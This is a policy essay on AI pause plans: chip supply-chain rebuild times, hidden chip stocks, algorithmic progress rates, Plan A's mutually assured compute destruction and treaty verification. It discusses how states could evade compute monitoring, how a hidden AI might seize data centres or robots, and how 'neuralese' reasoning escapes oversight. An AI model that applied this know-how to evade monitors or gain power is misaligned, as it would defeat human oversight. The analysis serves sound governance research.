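AI could shorten the work considerably. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help write, and the AI Futures Project expects better simulations and automated laboratories to reduce the number of experiments needed. But much of the remaining work is physical. Opticians have to polish and measure mirrors, and a wafer (the silicon disc that a fab prints chips on) spends about three months in an advanced fab. Engineers can test single steps more quickly, but a team that has to see finished chips before making the next change gets about four attempts a year.

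Suppose half of a twelve-year rebuild is design, programming and analysis, and AI makes this half five times faster. The rebuild would then take a little over seven years. Even if AI made this half instantaneous, the other half, which is physical work, would still take six years. Nobody knows the real split, and robots that could run experiments without people would shorten the physical half too.

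A country would also need chips to run the AI that helps it rebuild. One that had truly given up its AI chips would have little access to this help, while one that still had chips for inference could use them for the rebuild. Under a plan that keeps AI services running for the public, such as Krueger's hardwired pause, it would be safer to assume that a country breaking the ban has AI to do engineering work from the first day.

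### Two timelines

The table gives rough estimates, based on the cases above, of how long two hypothetical countries would each need to obtain 100,000 H100-equivalents if they broke a ban after several years. Both gave up their AI chips, but one mothballed its fabs with the machines in place, while the other has no fabs, machines or toolmakers.

| Step | Fabs mothballed | Fabs, machines and toolmakers gone | Order |
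|---|---|---|---|
| Rehire staff and restart suppliers | 3–12 months | 2–4 years | Starts at once |
| Develop a working lithography machine | Not needed | 3–5 years (immersion DUV) or 5–8 years (EUV) | In parallel with suppliers |
| Build the fab and its other tools | Not needed | 3–5 years | In parallel with lithography |
| Restore or develop memory and packaging | 6–12 months | 3–6 years | In parallel with lithography and the fab |
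| Make the machine reliable and tune the process | 3–6 months | 3–6 years (immersion DUV) or 4–7 years (EUV) | After the machine and fab exist |
| Make and install the chips | 6–9 months | About 1 year | Last |
| Total, allowing for overlap | About 1–2 years | 7–12 years (immersion DUV) or 10–16 years (EUV) | |

Training a model would add several months in every case.

The estimate for mothballed fabs is short because chipmakers can recover quickly when they still have their machines. In March 2011, an earthquake stopped the Naka plant of Renesas, a Japanese company that makes chips for cars. With its own staff and many workers lent by customers, Renesas restarted production in under three months and returned to full supply in about six. EUV machines are more delicate than Naka's, and a fab that had stood idle for ten years without spare parts might take much longer to restart than the estimate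 in the table. Once the fab was running, making the chips would add little time. A country that restored only 5% of the world's mid-2026 production could make 100,000 H100-equivalents in about a month.

For the country that lost everything, lithography accounts for almost all of the rebuilding time. Builders can put up a fab while engineers develop the lithography machines, but tuning the production process has to wait until the machines exist. Extra money would help more with the steps that can run in parallel than with developing the machines and then tuning the process. MIRI's estimate of a "decade or more" is therefore reasonable for rebuilding EUV, but somewhat high for a country that settled for immersion DUV, especially one with experienced engineers.

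All of this assumes that governments also removed the 28-nanometre fabs. Google's first AI chip, a 28-nanometre design from 2015, performed about 92 trillion operations a second, roughly a twentieth of the H100's rate. It could run models but not train them, and its memory was slow. A country with 28-nanometre fabs would have to design a better chip and make several million of them. Running them would use a huge amount of electricity, but building AI this way might take three or four years instead of ten.

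### Which measure buys the most time

Decommissioning existing chips is necessary but adds little delay by itself, because working fabs would soon replace them. Also halting production and mothballing the fabs would bring the rebuild time to one or two years. Dismantling the supply chain would raise it to between seven and sixteen years, so dismantling accounts for most of the delay.

The time needed to rebuild would depend more on the lithography machines and the companies that make them than on the fab buildings. According to Gwern, Intel halted work on Fab 42 in Arizona in January 2014, after about $1 billion of construction. When it returned to the empty building in 2017, it needed about three years to begin production, even with toolmakers ready to supply it. If governments closed the fabs but left the lithography toolmaker ASML in business, a country that could buy from it would need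 perhaps three to six years to rebuild. Closing ASML but letting the fabs keep their machines would cause even less delay at first, though the machines would wear out without parts and servicing. China's chipmakers have the same weakness today. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* describes an American bill, the MATCH Act, that would stop the servicing of their installed immersion DUV machines.

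Measures to prevent a rebuild would stop a country from doing the work in advance, but they would not slow the work itself. A government that spent five years developing lithography in secret, or under an exemption for ordinary chips, would have five fewer years of work left on the day it broke the ban. China finished its EUV prototype in early 2025, but the public did not learn of it until Reuters reported it that December.

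## How far the remaining chips and better algorithms could carry AI

Dismantling the supply chain would not delay a country that had kept enough AI chips through the ban. The number needed falls as researchers find more efficient methods, so a stock too small to matter on the day of the ban could become dangerous later, even if nobody made another chip.

### How many chips might remain

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, under which the United States and China would locate their AI chips, put them in data centres that both can inspect, and let AI advance slowly. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the project expects governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. The discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort to keep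 chips back would retain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute when the deal began. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which assumes that the world's stock will be several times larger by then.

Roughly 33 million H100-equivalents existed in mid-2026, and 1.5% of them would be about 500,000, enough for five clusters of the size that trained leading models in 2025. If Krueger is right that governments could find more than 99.9%, fewer than 33,000 would remain.

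Smuggling gives some idea of how well investigators find chips today. Court documents and press reports account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), less than half of its central estimate of the total. Estimates of China's whole stock are also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Inspectors with access to sales records and data centres should do much better than outside analysts, but they would start from these uncertain estimates.

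### How fast the need for compute falls

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. Inspectors would have to tighten their limits at the same rate. The paper's draft treaty bans groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. That limit would fall to less than one H100 after three years and to about a fiftieth of one after six, which is close to the rated speed of the AI circuits in a good 2023 phone.

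The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models from about a decade. Later estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho raised the best guess to tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This guess includes post-training, in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often keep their training compute secret, and the 2024 study assumed that they all had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

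Small experiments point to slower progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes one from September 2026 that trained small models using different combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The compute needed to reach a given test score fell by a factor of 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. But no model used more than 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in under two hours at its rated speed, and the experiment left out post-training and AI-written training data.

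Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance fell 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. They extrapolated from small experiments to large training runs.

### How long a covert project would need

Suppose a covert project has 1/R of the compute it needs. The need falls by a factor g each year, and a share s of the project's chips survives each year. After t years the gap has shrunk by a factor of (g·s)ᵗ, and the project succeeds when this equals R. The time in years is therefore

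t = ln R / ln(g·s)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The authors of *AI 2040* estimate that even a competent covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before the deal, so the table uses R = 30.

| Annual fall in compute needed (g) | Years if no chips fail (s = 1) | Years if 10% fail each year (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
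| 2.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 1.57 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| 1.3 | 13 | 22 |
| 1.1 | 36 | Never |

At the threefold rate, the project would succeed years before a country could rebuild its whole supply chain, so dismantling the chip industry would do little to delay the first dangerous AI. At 1.3, succeeding with the hidden chips would take about as long as rebuilding, or longer. How long a ban would last therefore depends heavily on g, the number researchers know least about.

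R is also uncertain. The figure of 30 compares the project with labs that had not yet built superintelligence, and nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. If it took ten times what those labs had, R would be 300, which would add about two years to the delay at g = 3 and almost nine at g = 1.3, assuming no chips failed. Finding nine-tenths of the remaining chips would have the same effect, so a more thorough search adds much more delay when research is slow.

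However, a single discovery could shorten the timeline. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another improvement of that size at the start of a ban would cut the thirteen years in the table to between five and six.

The formula also assumes that a training run has a fixed length, although a developer could make up for missing chips by training for longer. A run that takes three months on the full number of chips would take seven and a half years on a thirtieth of them. If g were 1.3 and no chips failed, the developer could wait two and a half years for better methods, train for almost four, and finish in a little over six years instead of the formula's thirteen. The real delay would probably be longer, because this estimate covers only one run and developers also use a lot of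 compute on experiments to find out what to train.

*AI 2040* uses a more detailed model and puts the chance that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10%. Astral Codex Ten reports that *AI 2040* forecasts such a project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. With R = 30, a decade corresponds to a g of about 1.4, well below the historical estimates for large models. A lower g makes sense under Plan A, which is meant to slow algorithmic progress, but the estimate depends on that part of the plan working.

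### How long AI chips last

Some of the best public data on chip failures comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faulty chips interrupted training 148 times in 54 days, and faults in their high-bandwidth memory interrupted it another 72 times. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 9% a year. Some of the chips probably worked again after a restart or repair, so the permanent losses were lower. The chips were also new and heavily used, and the failure rate after ten years could be quite different.

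AI chips can keep working after companies stop using them to train leading models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, notes that earlier generations were used for that purpose for about four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on chips of the H100's generation, which dates from 2022. Companies usually stop training on old chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A covert project that couldn't get newer chips would not have that reason to replace its old ones. Amin Vahdat, who oversees AI infrastructure at Google, said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully in use.

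If 10% of chips fail each year, about a third remain after ten years. When g·s equals 1, chip failures cancel out the improvement in methods, and the project never gets closer to its goal. Below 1, it falls further behind every year. g·s equals 1 when g is about 1.11 with 10% annual losses, or about 1.05 with 5% losses. Chip failures could therefore make a ban last indefinitely only if algorithmic progress had nearly stopped.

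### What would slow algorithmic progress

Removing most of the world's AI chips might itself slow the search for better methods. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by looking at where past gains came from. They removed newer features from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most features had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their combined reduction was smaller than the product of their separate reductions.

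The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks they replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they attributed 88% of the total gain (on a logarithmic scale) to the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more as compute grows. For small training runs, all the improvements since 2012 came to less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment found nearly the same rate at small scale by a different method.

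If most gains appear only in ever larger runs, a project with a fixed stock of chips would miss many of them. It might also fail to discover the methods that produce them, because a method that matters greatly at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test. Past rates of progress may also exaggerate what a covert project could expect. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger transformers can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. A project that began with today's best methods would already have most of the benefit of switching to transformers.

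This evidence has limits. Epoch AI points out that the study extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, from runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10²³. A covert project with tens of thousands of H100-equivalents could run far larger experiments than those in either study. Ho also notes that AI models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A small project could also benefit from better data, although filtering the same web pages more carefully has limited benefit.

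Research also needs experiments and people. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress, and lists compute for experiments as one of its inputs. A worldwide ban would reduce that input for everyone, including the outside researchers whose publications a covert project could read. But AI could itself speed up research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has observed that much past improvement in training data looks like work that automated researchers could do by trial and error. A ban that left capable AI models running might therefore slow research less than one that switched them off.

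### Phones and home computers

Consumer devices contain a great deal of computing power in total, but it is hard to combine. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. That would be hundreds of millions of devices. Slow connections and small memories make each device much less useful than its rated speed suggests. The largest successful training run spread over many locations reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

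The estimate assumes today's methods. If the need for compute fell threefold a year, one device in 100,000 would be enough after about eight years. That would be tens of thousands of machines, roughly what a very large company owns. If the need fell by a factor of 1.3 a year, reaching the same point would take about 34 years. These calculations leave out growth in the number and speed of devices, which is slow. Astral Codex Ten projects that, at current rates, consumer hardware will reach twice today's level in the mid-2030s. If growth were faster, Plan A would limit production through tradable permits or redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI.

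MIRI's researchers see this as one of the main reasons to stop algorithmic progress. They doubt that governments could monitor everyone's computers and think it would be wrong to try.

### Models already in circulation

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would remain available under any ban on chips. Recent ones cost more than $100 million to train, and a covert project could start from one for free. MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times that amount, respectively. R should therefore measure only the compute needed to turn an existing model into a dangerous one, which could be much less than training one from scratch would take.

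Existing models can also help train others through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an early language model while using about 3% of the compute needed to train the original. The result was still slightly weaker than the original, and a project aiming at superintelligence would have to surpass every model it could copy.

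Plan A would leave existing open-weight models alone and stop companies from training new ones after 2030. Astral Codex Ten estimated in 2026 that open-weight models would match Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends continued. The timing matters because running a downloaded model takes few chips. MIRI's researchers argue that once simply running a model could cause serious harm, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more intrusive measures.

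### Whether research must stop too

MIRI's proposed treaty would limit the use of chips and also ban research that could lead to superintelligence. MIRI's researchers expect steady progress to undermine any limit on compute, and worry that an advance like the transformer could do so without warning. They also think that an approach other than deep learning, the method behind today's AI, might need far less compute. In that case R could already be below 1 for a great many computer owners. The ban would cover a narrow field with perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of qualified researchers, and would allow specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

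Some readers of *AI 2040* want similar restrictions. One argues in the scenario's discussion that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Google published the transformer, for example, and its competitors built their products on it. The reader wants to make it a crime to spread advanced AI knowledge beyond researchers with security clearance, and cites the secrecy around radar and nuclear weapons as evidence that such rules can work for decades.

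*AI 2040* favors making research public while slowing it down. It predicts that companies would profit less from shared discoveries and so have less incentive to look for them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, also worries that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, though he is open to stricter rules if governments can reduce that harm. Another participant objected to secrecy because, if American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories but published nothing, both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm, and each could then use it without telling the other.

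Plan A relies more on growth in compute than on better algorithms, because a covert project can copy algorithms but not data centres. Dismantling the chip industry would instead restrict compute most tightly and leave better algorithms as the main source of progress. That makes a ban on research more important, unless the chip shortage itself slows research. One contributor to the scenario thinks it would, and would heavily restrict the supply of compute and let research continue at the resulting slower pace. The contributor expects this to gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. For a covert project with R = 30 and chips that never fail, a delay that long would require g to be between about 1.12 and 1.25. Both small-scale studies found faster progress than that, but they measured years when researchers had plenty of chips.

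The disagreement is widest over approaches that hardly depend on chips. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the decisive ideas to come from people working with very small models, and thinks tens of thousands of groups could then train a superintelligence from scratch. *AI 2040* replies that researchers have long tried to build more brain-like AI without success, and that sudden advances that work with little compute have been rare.

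## What happens if the ban ends or breaks down

Few people who plan a pause in AI expect it to last forever. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, aims only to prevent superintelligence from being built prematurely, as its title indicates. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that a fifty-year pause would probably collapse. START and New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran little more than two years after it took effect. Alexander also thinks governments should want the pause to end eventually, because advanced AI might help prevent nuclear wars and engineered pandemics.

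The danger when a pause ends depends partly on how many chips exist by then and how many better methods nobody has yet used. This unused potential is called an overhang. A policy can make AI safer for ten years and still leave a larger overhang than there was when it began.

### Plan A and Plan S

In *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. *AI 2040* mainly aims to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds the next one faster. Under its preferred Plan A, the United States and China agree to a shared ceiling on AI abilities and raise it gradually. They stop raising it for several years in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts, and use those systems for safety research. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040.

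Plan A slows software progress but lets compute grow. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a limit of fourfold annual growth in chip and robot production. The American cap in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 150 times the world's stock in mid-2026. Plan A favours compute growth over software progress because a government can destroy a data centre if the deal fails, but nobody can take back a published algorithm.

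Plan S shuts down AI development for an unspecified time by banning AI research in all major nations. It expects the work to become as taboo as human cloning, making progress at least ten times slower. But it leaves the chip industry in place. According to a passage quoted under *AI 2040 Plan A* on the Alignment Forum, fabs may "keep scaling up" slowly and under heavy regulation, although demand for AI chips would be lower.

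Both plans could fail. A member of the *AI 2040* team estimated a chance of around 50% that Plan A's deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040, in a reply under the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). By comparison, the team estimated a chance of about 10% that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts by then without being detected.

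### How much faster a restart could be

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the growth in compute would make such a failure much more dangerous. He compares the new data centres to dry tinder piled up inside a city while a fire waits outside the gates. The plan's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If C is the stock of compute when the pause ends, divided by the stock when it began, then

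speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ C)

A 100-fold increase is two tenfold steps, which gives 5² = 25, and a 10,000-fold increase is four, which gives 5⁴ = 625. The table applies the same formula to smaller stocks, assuming an explosion that would have taken one year at the start of the pause.

| Compute when the pause ends, relative to the start | Speed | Time for one year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times (Plan A, 2040) | 625 | 14 hours |
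| 100 times (Plan A, 2033) | 25 | 15 days |
| The same (frozen stock) | 1 | 1 year |
| Half | 0.62 | 19 months |
| One tenth | 0.2 | 5 years |
| 1.5% (the share Plan A expects governments to miss) | 0.05 | 19 years |

Freezing the stock of chips prevents a speed-up, and halving it adds only about seven months. Governments would have to remove most of the world's chips to slow an explosion by years, and even then better methods could cancel the effect. If a twofold improvement in methods is equivalent to doubling the number of chips, it would offset the halving. MIRI assumes that algorithms improve threefold each year, and at that rate a twofold improvement would take less than eight months.

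The numbers for Plan A are very rough. The project's own supplement gives an uncertain range for growth after 2033, which implies a speed-up of about 240 to 1,600 times by 2040. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that compute is only one input to research. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, researchers have to wait a week however many chips they own. If a tenth of a year's work consists of such waiting, doing the rest 25 times faster would shorten the year's work to about 50 days, and doing it 625 times faster would shorten it only to about 37. On that assumption, most of the danger from extra compute would come in the first three years of growth, and the next seven would add little.

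*Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed is a main cause of the risk. Its author expects the outcome to depend more on how well people understand AI safety when the explosion begins. That understanding should improve during the pause, and people and AI systems would also have some control over the explosion's speed. These are good reasons not to treat a 25-fold speed-up as 25 times the danger. Still, a government that needed two months to notice a problem and respond could do so in a year-long explosion but not in a two-week one.

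Davidson accepts that how much his objection matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion were coming anyway and were 99% likely to cause extinction, making it faster would change little. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, building all that compute could create a new danger.

Plan S has a similar problem, although it takes longer to appear. The commenter who quotes its rule on fabs calls the rule a mistake and says chip research is perhaps the most important thing to stop. Suppose the computing power a given budget buys doubles every two and a half years. After 20 years the same budget would buy 256 times as much, and by Davidson's formula an explosion on that budget would be about 48 times faster. Better algorithms would add much less speed if Plan S's research ban worked. At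 a tenth of the threefold rate, methods would improve about ninefold over the 20 years, making an explosion less than five times faster. The commenter would instead reduce the number of chips and fabs and ban research into more efficient chips, so that anyone who left the deal would take as long as possible to restart.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

*AI 2040* proposes to deal with the overhang through mutually assured compute destruction. Almost all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and their chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted messages. China's data centres would be in Canada and would depend on messages from the United States. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop sending messages and destroy the offender's data centres. The idea is a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks,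 Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Under their proposal, states deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects.

In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, said he wants a failed deal to return the world roughly to where it was before, which means getting rid of the data centres built under the deal. Each country would keep as much compute as it had before the deal, stored where its rival could not attack it. If everything worked, the speed-up would fall from a factor of 25 or 625 back to 1.

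Forethought points out that destroying the data centres would not be enough, because the fabs could replace them. Under Plan A, compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033. At that pace, the world's fabs would take less than three days to make as much computing power as existed when the deal began, though installing it would take longer. Robots could also rebuild the fabs. Plan A therefore puts each country's fabs and robots in zones that its rival can also destroy. By the late 2030s, those zones would contain most of the physical economy.

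Davidson's greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. If China caught the United States cheating, it could destroy the American data centres and expect to lose its own in return, or it could leave both standing and race. Striking would not help China win, because the United States would already be ahead and could have copied its model weights to safety. In 2040 China would have more than half as much compute as the United States if both kept their data centres, but only a tenth as much if both were reduced to their stored chips. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation discourages each side from attacking, but here the same fear would discourage the attack that is supposed to enforce the deal.

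The threat is credible only if both governments still believe, years later and under new leaders, that a fast intelligence explosion would be worse than losing most of their economies. They would also have to act within days, because a cheating government could tamper with the monitoring equipment, disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, and send troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests that governments might eventually let highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. Leaders could then no longer hesitate, but a false alarm could trigger strikes that destroy much of the world's industry.

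A third power would complicate the threat further. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so the United States could no longer stop a European project alone. If Europe and China cheated together, the United States would have no other power to help stop them.

Dismantling the supply chain in advance would avoid these problems. The chips would be gone before the deal could break down, so no government would have to carry out a threat in the middle of a crisis. Governments would also give up the industry at its present size, before another decade of growth made that much harder.

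### Pausing hardware instead of software

Davidson proposes to reverse Plan A. Governments would ban new AI compute and new fabs, and let AI improve slowly through better software. Because the stock of chips would not be growing, a broken deal would be less dangerous, and each country would have less reason to fear that another was about to race ahead.

Davidson concedes that progress through compute is probably safer while it lasts. A developer with plenty of chips can run a very large model that reasons in written words, which people and monitoring software can read. A developer with few chips has more reason to use a smaller model that reasons in "neuralese", lists of numbers passed from one step to the next that nobody can read directly. But Davidson thinks researchers will have to learn to make such systems safe at some point anyway, and he would rather they do it while there is less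 compute in the world.

Another drawback is that new software leaks to covert projects more easily than new chips do. Davidson would reduce this problem by improving security and favouring methods that work only at large scale. Developers could also design their software to run well only on their own unusual hardware. These measures might hold back a project with a few thousand chips but would do less against a government with hundreds of thousands.

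He is unsure which kind of progress is safer, but prefers pausing hardware because that choice would be easier to reverse. If governments froze hardware first and found they could not trust the small models, they could allow more chips. If they let hardware grow first and found they could not reliably detect cheating, they would have to demolish data centres and fabs that millions of people had come to depend on.

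The possibility that governments will later agree to end the ban favors freezing the chip industry over dismantling it. A frozen industry could supply AI chips again within about a year, while a dismantled one would need seven to sixteen years. The long rebuild would protect the world if one government broke the ban, but it would also keep governments from quickly resuming production if they agreed to end it. The choice depends on whether a violation or a joint decision to end the ban seems more likely.

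A freeze would also preserve the present balance of power. In Plan A's figures, the United States' share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. Plan A also makes all research public. Davidson fears that if the deal then failed, China could win the race and a single dictator could end up controlling the world. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship. China, however, would have a reason to refuse a freeze that kept its share at 8%.

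Another comment on LessWrong's copy of the essay supports hardware controls for a different reason. The commenter doubts that today's language models are close to an intelligence explosion, because they are slow to learn new skills deeply. But the money they attract pays for an enormous number of chips, which any researcher who found a better method could then use. On this view, limiting the chip supply makes sense even if the current kind of AI never becomes dangerous, because nobody can predict when someone will find a better method.

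The *AI 2040* contributor who hopes to gain 15 to 30 years through a chip shortage has a similar policy in mind and calls it "Plan A*". The contributor worked on the scenario with other staff of Lightcone, which runs LessWrong. The contributor considers Plan A* one of about five plans that can compete with Plan A, and would also support a version of Plan S that aimed for more than 25 years. The comment includes no calculation for either number.

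### A hidden project in a world without chips

The *AI 2040* reader who suggested destroying the fabs and the best EUV machines estimated that rebuilding the supply chain and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, even if everyone raced as soon as the deal failed. Governments could use those years to revive the deal.

The AI Futures Project replied that the proposal was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but raised the problem of covert projects. In its example, the world has adjusted to the loss of its chips by 2040, but talks about restarting AI safely are dragging on without agreement. Meanwhile, a covert project with 100,000 hidden chips has improved its methods by a factor of 10 or 100 and is a few years from automating AI research. The team said it had a model for such situations and that the result was not obvious either way.

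The same 100,000 chips would matter much more after a thorough dismantling than under Plan A. Under Plan A, the United States alone could have 50,000 times as many in 2032, and companies around the world would be running the most capable models the deal allowed. After a thorough dismantling, 100,000 might be the largest stock anywhere, and a country that discovered the project and wanted to match it would first have to rebuild the supply chain.

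The reader answered that a hidden AI would have few resources in such a world. To gain power, it would probably have to build robots, factories and more chips, which other governments would notice and could bomb. Under Plan A, the large data centres and the robots would already exist, and a covert project with a more capable AI might manage to seize a few percent of them. Just 2% of American computing power in 2032 would be 100 million H100-equivalents, a thousand times what the project had hidden. The reader also thought that spies would have a more than 70% chance of discovering a covert project, and that most hidden chips would fail after about five years, though Google's experience suggests that many last longer.

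The two arguments concern different dangers. If 100,000 chips were enough to produce an AI that could overpower everyone without new factories, dismantling the chip supply chain would give a covert project an advantage that nobody else could match for years. But dismantling it would hold back an AI that needed a large industrial base to do the same. The AI Futures Project's objection is therefore stronger if superintelligence needs less compute.

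The reader also expected the United States and China to be too afraid of AI to try. Another participant replied that fear would make both countries agree to a stricter limit, but each could still gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it slightly. The reader thought governments sometimes keep their promises even when they would gain by cheating.

They also disagreed about the value of the time gained. One commenter objected that if AI had neither improved nor done much useful work during the pause, even a slow restart would bring much less benefit than Plan A, which would spend those years using expert-level AI on safety research. The reader was instead relying on politics to improve, as it had between France and Germany, which were bitter rivals a century ago and are now close allies. If the great powers of 2126 got along as well, the reader would feel much better about a slow restart.

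## Monitoring, consent and enforcement

No government is likely to give up its AI chips unless it can check that its rivals have done the same. People who favour removing chips argue that their plan is easier to verify, because an inspector can see that a fab has closed but cannot easily see what a working data centre is computing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper by MIRI researchers, says that rival states could each easily verify a worldwide halt to production without the other's help. The researchers still prefer a monitored halt, under which people keep their chips and inspectors watch what the chips do.

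### MIRI's monitored halt

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Many existing models already exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, so the draft also limits further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP. It allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

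Within 120 days, each country would have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared site open to inspectors. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them, so today's chatbots would stay online. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so banned training would be impractical on a group small enough to go unmonitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

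A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours. Occasional visits would be far too slow to catch that, so the draft calls for continuous monitoring, with inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. MIRI compares this to American nuclear power plants, each of which has two resident government inspectors.

The hardest task is telling whether chips are training a model or running one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think limiting the connections between chips is especially promising. Chips training a model constantly exchange large amounts of data to correct its weights, while chips answering users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but give the group only a slow link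 to everything else. The group could still serve users but would be nearly useless in a larger training run, and the owner would not have to show anyone its code.

This would slow a cheater but not stop one. A single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, so inspectors would have weeks to notice instead of hours. Scher and Thiergart also consider rerunning a sample of the owner's declared work, but that requires a computer that both governments trust. Power readings alone would probably not be enough against a state trying to disguise its training. Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods need years of research, although physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology.

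A year later, MIRI's researchers knew of no significant progress on monitoring devices built into chips, and they expected good ones to take another two to five years. The draft requires a site's owner to switch off its chips until inspectors can verify how the site uses them. If a monitored halt began soon, it might therefore at first shut down some of the AI services it is meant to preserve.

### Which tasks would disappear

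The table compares what inspectors would have to do under three policies. The production halt has no other rules attached. In the last column, governments dismantle the supply chain and also decommission existing chips.

| Task | Monitored halt | Production halt alone | Dismantling and decommissioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell inference from training | Yes, continuously | No, since training stays legal | No |
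| Follow new AI chips from fab to data centre | Yes | No | No |
| Check what working fabs make | Yes | Yes | Yes, at any older fabs left open |
| Find existing AI chips | Yes | No | Yes |
| Watch for new fabs and control sales of chipmaking tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check that closed production lines stay closed | Only where monitoring has failed | Yes | Yes |
| Look for banned AI research | Yes | No | Only if the ban covers research |

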